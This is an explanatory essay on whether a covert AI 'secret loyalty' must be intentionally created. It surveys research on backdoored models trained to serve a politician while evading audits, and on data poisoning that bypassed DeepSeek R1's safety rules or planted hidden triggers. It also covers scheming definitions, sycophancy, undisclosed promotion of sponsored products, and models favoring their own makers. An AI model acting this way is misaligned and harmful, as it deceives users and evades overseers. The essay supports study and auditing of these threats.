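# Must a covert AI loyalty be intended, or can unintended slant qualify?

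## What a covert AI loyalty is, and where its definitions disagree about intent

A covert AI loyalty is an undisclosed disposition of an AI system to advance one particular actor's interests. The actor can be a government, a company, a political party or a single person. Researchers usually call this a "secret loyalty" and call the favored actor the "principal". "Beneficiary" is clearer, because "principal" also means whoever gives the model its instructions. Interest in the subject grew out of worries about concentrated power. Tom Davidson and colleagues warned that hard-to-detect loyalties could help a small group stage a coup with AI, and other researchers have since tried to define such loyalties, build small examples of them and find ways to detect them. They disagree about whether a disposition counts as a loyalty only if someone deliberately created it.

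Two cases show the disagreement. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a language model that anyone can download, to encourage users toward extreme harmful actions in favor of one specific politician. The models do this only under narrow conditions and otherwise behave as ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger wanted to test whether auditors who cannot look inside the model would notice. The auditors mostly did not, and detection stayed low even when they were told who the politician was. If someone released such a model without disclosing its loyalty, almost everyone would readily call it secretly loyal.

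The other case is imaginary. A company sells headphones and also trains a shopping assistant. When users ask for a good pair, the assistant puts the company's own brand first more often than price or quality would justify. Nobody at the company planned this. The model picked up the bias from training text that happened to contain a great deal of the company's marketing. The assistant therefore advances the company's interests without its users knowing. Does it carry the same label as the politician model?

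### Where a slant can come from

A slant is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs toward a product, party or view, whatever its cause. It can enter at several points between the start of training and the moment a user types a question.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the developer (the organization that trains the model) trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. This process adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Nobody reads all of the text beforehand, so a company that appears in it often and in a good light may be described favorably in the model's answers although no one chose that result. Outsiders can also exploit this lack of review by planting text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on attacks that tamper with AI models, describes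 how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its R1 model on them, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules. The report also cites an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden trigger.

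Fine-tuning comes afterward. It trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, turning a text predictor into an assistant with certain skills and manners. Anyone who has the weights can do it, as Lamerton and Roger did with Qwen. Since a person usually picks the examples, a slant introduced at this stage tends to result from a human choice, though that choice may have been made for another reason.

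When a model learns from human feedback, people rate or compare its answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The model picks up what the raters like, including things they would not defend on reflection. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, mention mirroring a user's beliefs as an unintended effect of such training. They recall a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users so readily that it endorsed hugging a cactus. OpenAI later withdrew that version.

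A finished model then goes into a product, usually with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user often cannot see. A business can use the prompt to set a tone, rule out topics or promote a brand, and anyone who reads the prompt can see what the business intended. Srivastav and colleagues point to reports of mental health applications whose operators had prompted the model to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising.

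The wrapper is the software around the model, including its prompts and tools. It controls which documents the model can consult, where requests go and what the user sees. A wrapper can slant answers by itself. Srivastav and colleagues left two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, unmodified and built a workflow around them that steered the answer whenever a chosen topic or context came up. The workflow induced all ten of the manipulative behaviors they studied. The same model can therefore be slanted in one product but not in another, so it is better to speak of the loyalty of an AI system than of a model alone.

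### What the definitions require of the cause

The most explicit requirement of intent is in an announcement that Kwon and nine co-authors posted on 13 May 2026. They say a model has a secret loyalty when someone has "intentionally caused" it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary in the research group's newsletter, repeats that phrase and the announcement's two scales for classifying loyalties. The first ranges from loyalties activated by a narrow trigger to those where the model judges every context for itself. The second ranges from a single fixed action to actions the model chooses for itself. Neither scale concerns how the loyalty arose.

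In the abstract of the announced paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose "outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor" without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. They omit the word "intentionally", which appears in the announcement, so the headphone assistant qualifies under the abstract's definition but not under the announcement's.

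Abstracts are short, and Kwon and colleagues may have left intent out of their definition because they thought it too obvious to state. Further on they describe secret loyalties as "designed to evade" public scrutiny, which implies a designer. Other parts of the abstract point the opposite way. Kwon and colleagues separate secret loyalties from emergent misalignment (harmful tendencies that arise in training without anyone aiming at them) by the fact that a loyalty has a specific beneficiary. This distinction concerns what the model favors and leaves open how it came to favor it. They also offer as evidence a deployed model, evidently Grok 4, that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer called the behavior unintended. If intent is a condition, that case can only illustrate what a loyalty would look like and cannot be an instance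 of one.

Several looser definitions omit the cause of the loyalty and attribute a purpose to the model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, another post by Kwon, describes an AI "covertly" pursuing goals on behalf of a specific actor. According to *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, from the AI safety research training program MATS, the two lead a research stream there on models that covertly *try* to advance someone's interests. A model can pursue goals or try to advance interests regardless of what its makers wanted. For example, it could try to help its developer's chief executive although nobody wanted it to. Conversely, a saboteur could want a model to serve a government and achieve this through a crude statistical habit that hardly counts as trying. A definition can therefore require a purpose in the person who caused the loyalty, in the model, in both, or in neither.

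Definitions that don't mention a cause were not necessarily meant to include unintended cases, because most of this literature is written with an attacker in mind. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), for instance, starts from a malicious actor who corrupts training data so that advanced systems will help that actor seize power. A writer focused on that threat has little reason to ask whether an accidental slant counts as a loyalty.

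One definition does address intent, and it excludes unintended slant. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an October 2025 post by Banerjee, first describes a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a particular actor's interests while concealing this from detection. The post then excludes models that become misaligned through accidental factors, models whose loyalty is in plain view, and models that merely drop their refusals on reading a password. It reserves the term for sophisticated conduct on a malicious actor's behalf, such as scheming, which means deceiving one's overseers in pursuit of a hidden goal. The headphone assistant doesn't qualify, because its slant is accidental and it isn't scheming. It is less clear whether Banerjee considers these separate reasons, since the post excludes accidental misalignment in general and does not discuss a model that became loyal to a particular person by accident.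 *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a later post by Banerjee, describes the loyalty as concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer. That description most naturally fits a model that serves an insider or a foreign state working without the developer's knowledge. It fits the headphone maker badly, because the company benefits from the slant but knows as little about it as its customers do.

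Srivastav and colleagues go furthest the other way. They use "hidden intentions" to mean covert agendas in a model's outputs that can steer what users believe or do. These may emerge unintentionally, or someone may introduce them deliberately, for example by poisoning data, so a hidden intention in their usage need not be anyone's. Each of their ten categories has a "manipulation goal", but the goal describes the direction in which the output pushes. One category, commercial manipulation, is close to the headphone case. It covers a model that recommends affiliated products or mentions a branded appliance in cooking advice without disclosing sponsorship. Others, such as insecure code or excessive refusals, have no particular beneficiary, so the concept is broader than covert loyalty in what it covers as well as in how it can arise.

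Srivastav and colleagues also looked for these behaviors in publicly available models. For each category, they gave five prompts to each of three models, and three annotators judged the answers. Every model produced at least one example. In their example of commercial manipulation, a small DeepSeek model asked about Chevrolet and Dongfeng cars wrote of "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The answer is slanted in a sense, but a reader can't tell from it alone whether anyone put the slant there or whom it serves. In their laboratory tests, the researchers knew which answers were slanted because they had built the workflow that slanted them. They concede that a deployed product offers no such reference point. Applying a definition that depends on a slant's origin therefore requires evidence beyond the outputs.

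Banerjee and Aarne approach intent through computer security. They define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications, and they treat every loss of it that they discuss as an attack. They rank three forms of what they call model subversion by severity. Systematic ideological bias is the least concerning. Next are basic backdoors, in which a trigger sets off malicious behavior in an otherwise normal model. The worst are sophisticated secret loyalties, in which the model schemes for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. They add that whether an attack produces a backdoor or a loyalty depends mainly on how capable the model is, since an attacker might use the same poisoned data for either. Under this scheme, the politician model looks more like a backdoor than a loyalty because it acts only under narrow conditions. The headphone assistant doesn't fit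 the scheme because there is no attacker.

| Definition | What it requires of the cause | Politician model, if released in secret | Headphone assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement by Kwon and co-authors | Someone caused it intentionally | Loyalty | Not a loyalty |
| Abstract by Kwon and colleagues | Nothing stated | Loyalty | Loyalty |
| Banerjee (2025) | No accidents | Loyalty, probably | Not a loyalty |
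| Srivastav and colleagues | Nothing; either origin will do | Hidden intention | Hidden intention |
| Banerjee and Aarne | An attack | Nearer to a backdoor | Outside the scheme |

### Origin and content

The LessWrong post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* offers a more exact way to state the disagreement. It sorts the motives that might lead a model to scheme by origin (whether an attacker inserted the motive or it emerged from training) and by content (whether it is loyalty to a particular actor or something else). This gives four categories, and the post includes an example of each.

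| | Loyalty to a particular actor | Some other hidden motive |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted on purpose | An employee of an AI company tampers with training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist poisons pretraining data to insert an ideology |
| Arose by accident | A badly designed reward leads the model to acquire a loyalty to the chief executive | The model acquires a drive for self-preservation during training |

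The author thinks earlier discussion merged the two axes, treating loyalties as inserted and everything else as accidental. The author considers this reasonable because most of the probability lies in those two combinations. This is a guess, not based on a count of cases, but it accounts for definitions like Banerjee's, which rule out accidents without specifically addressing accidental loyalties. The grid has a separate cell for "accidental secret loyalty", so the word "intentional" in the post's title is a real restriction. The word may have been added later, since the post's web address lacks it.

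Some fears about secret loyalties depend on an attacker having planted them. An attacker can study the audits and tune the model until it passes them, which an ordinary training process does not do. But an attacker also has to get data, code or altered weights into the developer's pipeline, which leaves traces that access controls and logs can catch. Penalties can deter an attacker, and giving the model exactly the intended goal may be hard. None of this applies to unintended slant, where nobody inserts anything into the pipeline and there is nobody to deter.

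Other features of a covert loyalty come from its content, so an accidental loyalty has them too. The list of plausible beneficiaries is short, so an auditor can check each one, for instance by testing whether the model complies more readily when a request seems to come from them. A loyal model may need some way to recognize its beneficiary, and an auditor can exploit this by impersonating that person. The beneficiary's interests also depend on the world as it is, which rules out some of the more destructive plans open to a model with an alien goal. The model also has a potential ally with money, authority or legal protection.

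The post is stricter about content than its grid suggests. If a beneficiary cares about animal welfare, a model that cares about it for its own sake will serve the beneficiary's interests, but the author does not count that model as loyal. To count, the model must promote animal welfare *because* the beneficiary's interests include it. By that rule, an assistant that simply rates a company's headphones too highly is not loyal to the company. Yet the author also lists an unjustifiably high opinion of the beneficiary among the ways a loyalty might present itself, and the headphone assistant may well have such an opinion of the company. So this hypothetical case is borderline even if we ignore how the slant arose.

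### What to call it, how dangerous it is, who answers for it

Part of the trouble is that people expect one word to settle three questions. Classification is whether a case counts as a covert loyalty. Danger is what the system may do, how much damage would follow, and how likely anyone is to notice in time. Responsibility is who must answer for the case, and how severely. Intent could be decisive for one of these questions and irrelevant to another.

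Banerjee and Aarne rank bias as the least dangerous because it shows up everywhere, so an evaluator can find it by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. This argument rests on visibility, so it would hold just as well for a bias that nobody planted. They note that a bias is hard to remove once found and that people disagree about what neutral would mean. Tests by Srivastav and colleagues suggest that bias can also be hard to find. They used GPT-4.1 as a judge and told it which of ten behaviors to look for. On average it wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers and missed 12% of manipulated ones. Half the answers in the test set were manipulated. If only 100 in 10,000 were, the judge would catch 88 of them and also flag 990 clean ones, so about one flag in twelve would be right. Another OpenAI model, o3, missed 52% of manipulated answers when it wasn't told which behavior to expect.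 These results do not refute Banerjee and Aarne, because an evaluator who probes one suspected bias with many questions is much better placed than a judge of single answers. But the ease they count on depends on the evaluator already knowing which slant to suspect.

The LessWrong post shows that the three matters can diverge in a single case, in which a model has accidentally become loyal to its developer's chief executive. The author calls this a secret loyalty without hesitation, but thinks it less worrying than a planted one because it does not come with a power-seeking executive. The author expects that an executive who discovered it would be more likely to report it and support a fix than to use it for a coup, but reckons that "probably at least two" heads of AI companies would side with the model.

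If a language model's loyalty to an employee looks like just another quirk, that would justify investigating the model but not the employee. The more prominent the employee is in the training data, the weaker the loyalty is as evidence against them. Signs that someone had optimized the loyalty for stealth would be more incriminating. The author adds that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, planted ones will be easier to pass off as accidental.

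## What it means to intend a loyalty, and whose intention counts

A definition that requires someone to have "intentionally caused" a loyalty, as Forethought's does, leaves open what that person must have intended. It could be the step that changed the system, the favoritism in its answers, the benefit to the beneficiary, or the concealment. Any one of these can occur without the others, as the imaginary headphone company with the biased shopping assistant shows.

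Suppose an engineer adds a company's manuals and support pages to the fine-tuning data so that the assistant can answer questions about battery life. She intends the training step, but if the assistant then starts to overrate the company's headphones, that is a by-product she did not want. She does not care whether the company sells more, and she is hiding nothing.

A colleague believes only this company's headphones protect people's hearing properly, so he adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to recommend them first. He intends the favoritism. No training takes place, he would write the same line for a rival's product, and he assumes the website tells shoppers about the preference.

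The sales director intends only the benefit. She asks for an assistant that brings in more revenue, expects it to do this by answering quickly and accurately, and leaves the method to others. Her team rewards the assistant for profitable sales. The house brand has the best margins, so the assistant learns to push it.

A press officer then hears about the slant. She finds it embarrassing and wants the engineers to remove it, but meanwhile she tells the staff not to mention it. She intends the concealment but not the slant.

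Read literally, Forethought's wording requires an intention to advance someone's interests, and it counts the loyalty as concealed if nobody disclosed it. The sales director therefore seems to qualify, but so does nearly every business with a shopping assistant, since they all want it to make money. Shoppers expect that, but not the distorted ranking, which the sales director never chose. A definition could require that someone intend the favoritism itself, but that would include the colleague who worries about hearing and has no interest in the company's profits. Philosophers say that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. He meant to recommend these headphones but not to enrich their maker, although he did both with one line of text.

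### Degrees of intention

People can also be at fault for causing something they didn't want. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, has a scale of four mental states for judging this. The table applies the scale to the slant in the assistant's recommendations.

| Mental state | What the Code requires for a result | At the headphone company |
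|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A manager trains the assistant to put the house brand first |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A manager approves marketing text as training data for other reasons, after trial runs have tilted every time |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager hears that the text may tilt the assistant and skips the test |
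| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Nobody thinks of the risk, though any careful team would have |

Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act. A developer that takes reasonable care and still ends up with a slanted model is in none of the four states.

The Code applies this scale separately to each element of an offense, and the same method suits a covert loyalty. A company can add training data on purpose, be reckless about the favoritism that follows, and be merely negligent about who profits. Missing disclosure is best treated as a circumstance, and the Code's test of purpose for circumstances requires only that the person know, believe or hope that they exist. Someone who wants the slant and knows that users have not heard about it would therefore meet the test for both the slant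 and the missing disclosure, even without wanting the secrecy for its own sake.

Under the Code, a conditional purpose is still a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm that the law aims to prevent. Someone who wants a model to help a politician only if an election goes badly would still count as intending the loyalty. This matters because a deliberate loyalty may be built to stay dormant most of the time. The Code also treats "intentionally" as a synonym for "purposely". If "intentionally caused" had that meaning in the definition by Kwon and co-authors, a manager who approved the training for some other reason, knowing for certain that the assistant would be slanted, would not have created a secret loyalty.

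A rule that doesn't mention a mental state may still require one. When a criminal statute names none, the Code by default requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and negligence is not enough. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* omits the word "intentionally", and no similar default settles whether intent is required.

### Side effects that people foresee

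The distinction between purpose and knowledge is much older than the Code. Christian ethicists, starting with Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defense, developed the principle of double effect for acts that have both a good and a bad result. It permits such an act only if the act is acceptable in itself, the agent does not intend the bad result as an end or a means, and the good result is important enough to justify the bad one. The agent must also take care to keep the harm small.

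The usual illustration involves two wartime pilots. One bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that people living nearby will die. The other bombs the same people to break the enemy's morale. If the residents all survived, the second pilot's plan would fail, but the first pilot's would be unaffected.

We can ask the same question about the assistant, namely whether anyone at the company would count it as a setback if the slant vanished overnight. A manager who approved the marketing text to make answers more accurate would be relieved. A manager who needed the slant to reach a sales target would count its loss as a setback. She intended the slant even if she cares only about the target, because she chose favoritism as her means. Under the principle, the first manager, who merely foresaw the slant, still has to show that the better answers were worth it and that he tried to limit the damage.

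Ordinary speakers don't seem to draw the line where the Code and the principle do. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. In both stories the chairman answers that he doesn't care about the environment at all and only wants profit, and the program goes ahead with the expected result. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said he did not help it intentionally.

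Knobe repeated the test on 42 people with a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire and cares only about taking a hill. Of those asked about the harm, 77% called it intentional, and of those asked about the help, 70% said it was not. Across both experiments, on a scale from 0 to 6, blame for harm averaged 4.8 and praise for help averaged 1.4. Knobe suggested that this difference may explain why people call the harm intentional but not the help.

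Small samples of people in a park are weak evidence, but larger studies have found the same pattern. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts, both successful. One of them, the large Many Labs 2 project, found a somewhat bigger effect than Knobe had. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of these, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial positions and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants, though the researchers present these comparisons as exploratory. However, an Iranian study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tried various scenarios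 and found no significant asymmetry in any of them. The effect is strong where most researchers have looked, but it may not be universal.

Researchers still dispute what the answers mean. Perhaps respondents know that the chairman did not intend the harm and call it intentional only because a "no" would sound like an excuse. Lindauer and Southwood seemed to confirm this in 2021, when they asked people to rate a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly and deserves blame. People tended to agree. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people had agreed because the statement blamed the chairman, even if they did not fully accept the rest of it. They asked 67 people to rank all four combinations of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. Respondents could therefore blame the chairman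 without calling the harm intentional, but about 52% ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first, compared with 21% for "not intentional but blameworthy".

Suppose the chairman runs an AI company. An adviser tells him that some new training data will improve the assistant and also tilt it toward the company's products, and he replies that he doesn't care about the tilt. Under the Code, he acts knowingly but not purposely. If people judge AI slant as they judge pollution, which none of these experiments tested, most would say that he slanted the assistant intentionally. They might also say so more readily when they dislike the beneficiary, so that a tilt toward a tobacco company would seem intentional and the same tilt toward a children's hospital would not. A definition should not depend on whether people like the beneficiary, and it can avoid this problem by using "on purpose" or "knowingly"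 instead of "intentionally".

The German data also show that people can blame someone for harm they don't consider intentional. The 110 respondents who thought the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame score of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.3 from those who thought he had.

### Employees, customers and strangers

So far, the person intending the loyalty has worked at the company that makes the assistant. Banerjee and Aarne list others who might tamper with a model. Insiders have direct access to training systems and data, and may act out of ideology or a grievance, or because a foreign state has recruited them. States can also break into networks. Terrorists, with less money and skill, would have to poison public datasets. The list also includes a misaligned AI that tampers with training to pursue its own goals, though the phrase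 "someone caused it on purpose" was not written with an AI in mind.

When an employee builds a loyalty into a model alone and against company policy, the employee intends it but the employer, which is one of the victims, does not. When a chief executive orders the same change through the usual channels, it is hard to say that the company did not intend it. The model might be identical in both cases. The auditors in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* mostly missed the loyalty itself, so a model's behavior is even less likely to reveal who wanted it.

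A more common case is a customer, such as a business that rents a model and writes its system prompt, wanting favoritism that the model's developer never considered. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a flight-booking assistant. In the system prompt, the researchers asked the model to prioritize airlines that pay the booking company a commission. They worded the request as a suggestion to see what each model would do with some latitude, and they drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial so that a model's existing bias toward particular airlines would not distort the results. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

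Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning left the results about the same. In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user's apparent wealth and whether the model reasoned first. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when models raised a sponsored flight, they did not mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

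In this setup the booking company intends the favoritism, its own commission, and the airline's gain as the means of earning that commission. But Wu and colleagues describe the instruction as concerning which flights to prioritize, and they count the silence about sponsorship among the models' own behaviors. Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended sponsored flights less often than most, left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time when it mentioned a sponsored flight. A company can therefore end up with a covert loyalty without having asked for the concealment.

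The developer also contributes considerably to the outcome, even if it intended none of this. When the system prompt encouraged models to promote payday lenders to people in financial trouble if this was necessary for the user's benefit, Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of trials and every other model in at least 60%. How closely a model follows a customer's intention depends on how the developer trained it. Sometimes the outcome even runs against the customer's wishes. Wu and colleagues tried prompts that told the model to serve only the user, only the company, or both equally. Most models moved in the direction requested, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost all of these prompts, often more than 90% of the time, including when told to serve only the user.

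An AI model may favor a customer without being asked to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models in settings where the model reports to a chief executive, and its findings suggest that the models acted for the executive's personal benefit. Factors specific to the company or project, such as how close the firm was to an earnings target, did not explain the results. The paper calls this behavior structural sycophancy because it comes from the reporting relationship. Whoever sets up such a relationship probably intends only the reporting line.

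The person who most clearly intends the slant may be an outsider with no contact with the developer. An investor in the headphone company might fill web forums with flattering reviews, hoping that future models will learn from them. A developer that has never heard of him later trains a general-purpose assistant on web text, and the assistant overrates the headphones. The investor wanted the favoritism and the benefit and told nobody, while the developer wanted neither and was at worst negligent in checking its data.

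Under Kwon and co-authors' wording, this is a secret loyalty, since the phrase "has been intentionally caused" does not specify by whom. The investor intended the loyalty but the developer did not, so whether it was intended depends on whose intention is in question.

The result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants the label to describe the model itself. Suppose the reviews came from enthusiasts who loved the headphones and wrote for other people. The text and the model could be identical, yet there would be no deliberate loyalty, because the reviewers had different intentions. A state news agency that writes for its own public raises a similar question. In practice, the web would contain both kinds of review. If the developer's filters caught all the investor's posts and the slant came entirely from the enthusiasts, the investor would have got the slant he wanted and tried to produce, but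 he would not have caused it. If some of his posts got through, a definition that requires intentional causing would need a rule for how much of the slant they must explain.

### Can a company intend what none of its people intend?

Of those whose intention might count, the organization itself is the hardest case. Under the Model Penal Code, a "person" can be a corporation "where relevant", but acting purposely means having a "conscious object", and it is not obvious whose consciousness that would be in a corporation.

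In a 1979 article on the corporation as a moral person, Peter French located a corporation's intentions in its internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who decides what and the rules by which a decision counts as the company's own. Executives may each vote for a plan because of a promotion, a friendship or a bribe. French thought that if the decision passes through this structure and fits established policy, the company also has its own reason for it, which may differ from every executive's private reason.

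Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* describes the gap between a group and its members more precisely. Suppose the headphone company's policy is that the assistant should put the house brand first if the answers to three questions are all yes, and a committee of three votes on each question separately.

| Member | Is the brand as good as its rivals? | Do shoppers expect a maker's assistant to favor it? | Is the profit worth the complaints? | Member's own view of the plan |
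|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Sales | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Finance | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

Suppose a committee of three sets a policy by voting separately on the questions that determine it. Each question passes by two votes to one, so the policy requires the company to put its brand first, although every member thinks it should not. Engineers then carry out the policy because it is their job. The favoritism is not an accident, even though nobody involved wants it. List and Pettit argue that a group that keeps its judgments consistent in this way and acts on them can be an agent with attitudes of its own.

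Critics such as the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez reply that only beings with minds have intentions. On this view, talk of corporate intention is a convenient way to summarize what various people did, and describing their acts differently does not create a new mind. In the committee example, the members agreed to be bound by the vote and knew that it might go against them, so each may after all have had a conditional intention to favor the brand if the procedure called for it. Another worry is that blaming the company lets the individuals escape blame. Defenders of group agency answer that a company can keep a policy for decades while its staff turns over completely, and that someone who knew only each member's opinion of the plan would predict the wrong result. That is a good reason to treat the company as an agent when predicting what it will do, but it is less clear whether it is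 enough for moral blame.

For covert loyalties, the dispute over corporate intention matters only when the company decided on the favoritism through its own rules and none of its people wanted it. If any individual meant the model to favor the company, then "someone" intended the loyalty, and the label applies whether or not the company also intended it. If no individual meant it to and no procedure adopted the aim, there is no corporate intention on French's account either. That would be so if the marketing team published a great deal of text, the data team collected it, and the product team dropped a test to meet a deadline.

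## Unintended favoring of a developer's own products

A slant that nobody wanted and no company procedure adopted still has causes, which researchers were classifying long before language models existed. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others, whatever its designers wanted. This definition excludes random errors, even when the result is unfair, and regular tilts that treat nobody unfairly.

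Friedman and Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) sorts bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes older than the system, as when lending software carries on a bank's prejudice against certain neighborhoods. People may build it in on purpose, or unconsciously despite the best intentions. Technical bias comes from technical limits and the ways designers work around them. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers expected.

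One of their cases resembles the headphone assistant. In the 1980s American Airlines and United owned the leading flight reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, and rival airlines complained that the rankings favored the owners. Part of the problem was a rule that ranked trips on a single airline above trips that changed airlines. The rule seems convenient for passengers, but it put foreign airlines at a disadvantage. They couldn't fly routes inside the United States, so many of their connections appeared lower in the list, and travel agents booked most tickets from the first screen. The rule would have had this effect whatever its designers intended.

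A language model can come to favor its maker in at least four ways without anyone intending it. The maker's brand may be prominent in the training text. The model may associate good qualities with whatever name it is given. The people who rate its answers may reward favoritism without noticing. The software around the model may also point toward the maker's products.

### Telling favoritism from merit

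A model that recommends its maker's product may be right, so measuring favoritism requires a standard for what an even-handed model would recommend. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rank competing AI models for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational tasks, then compared the rankings with benchmark scores. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. Models from all three companies did this, OpenAI's most strongly.

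Suppose benchmarks place a company's model third on each of five questions, but the company's assistant ranks it third on four and second on the fifth. Its average rank is then (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2) / 5 = 2.8 instead of 3, a lift of 0.2. The lift would be the same if the assistant moved the model up one place on three questions and down one place on the other two. An average this small is compatible with occasional favoritism or with a lot of noise that leans slightly one way. It also inherits any flaw in the benchmarks, which may miss qualities that a buyer reasonably cares about. Nor does it establish intent, since a company could produce this gap by skewing the rankings on purpose, or without meaning to, if the assistant learned from the company's many press releases on the web.

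Some tests have no such standard. *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark for manipulative behavior in chatbots, includes prompts that ask which AI model is the most advanced, or how the model would rate its own abilities against others. Its name comes from "dark pattern", a web design term for a layout that tricks people into something. The term suggests that a designer intends the trick, but a boastful answer can't show whether anyone intended it.

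Another option is to compare a model's choices with chance. In *DecisionBench* (2026), a model working on a long task can delegate parts of it to other models from a pool of eleven. If a company has three models in the pool and one is delegating, random choice among the remaining ten would send 20% of jobs to the company's other two. GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance predicts, though it delegated only 52 times. Gemini 3 Flash, with 594 delegations, chose Google models 1.48 times as often. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google models only 0.70 times as often as chance predicts. Chance is a crude standard, because choosing a model from the same company for its ability isn't favoritism. Still, if Google had a policy of self-promotion, one would not expect two of its models to lean in opposite directions.

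*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses a better standard by comparing models with others whose developers have no stake in the choice. The study uses 20 programming scenarios in which the code has to call an outside service, such as file storage or translation, and several companies offer comparable ones. Ten of the models came from companies with a stake in the choice, counting OpenAI's models as Microsoft's because of the partnership between the two. Three others, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as controls. For each scenario, the researchers took the share of a model's programs that used its own company's services and subtracted the share of the controls' programs that used those services. If a Google model picked Google's storage 60% of the time and the controls picked it 45% of the time, the bias for that scenario would be 15 percentage points.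 The final score averages these differences, giving more weight to scenarios with more output.

Six of the ten models had a statistically significant bias toward their own side. The bias was largest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini at 7.9. Listing the alternatives in the prompt, with documentation, reduced the bias for some models and increased it for others. In this setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the controls did. Catal and colleagues caution that their results concern the code and are not evidence of intent. They also leave open whether the cause is the training data, the model's architecture or the way it generates answers.

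### Brands that fill the training text

Subtracting the controls matters because models can choose a brand simply because it is famous. One of the 20 scenarios asked for a "publish and subscribe" (Pub/Sub) messaging service, and Google sells one called Cloud Pub/Sub. Every model that Catal and colleagues tried, including the controls, wrote code for Google's service, except for Amazon's models, which used Amazon's. Because models from companies with nothing to gain also chose Google's service, Gemini's choice adds nothing to its score, though it would look like loyalty to Google if considered alone.

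A pretrained model predicts the next word, so where a product name fits, it is likely to name a product that people discuss constantly. Large AI companies are among the most discussed companies in the world, so their models will often recommend them, for the same reason other companies' models do. The same effect can favor a developer's rivals. *LLM Whisperer* (2024) reports that a version of Google's Gemma, asked to recommend a language model, named one of Google's 2.56% of the time, while Meta's Llama models did so at least 7.84% of the time. For search engines and phones, Gemma favored Google more than Llama did. One likely reason for the language model result is that a model learns from text written before its own release, when its rivals' products were better known. Those models are now old, but the mechanism has not changed.

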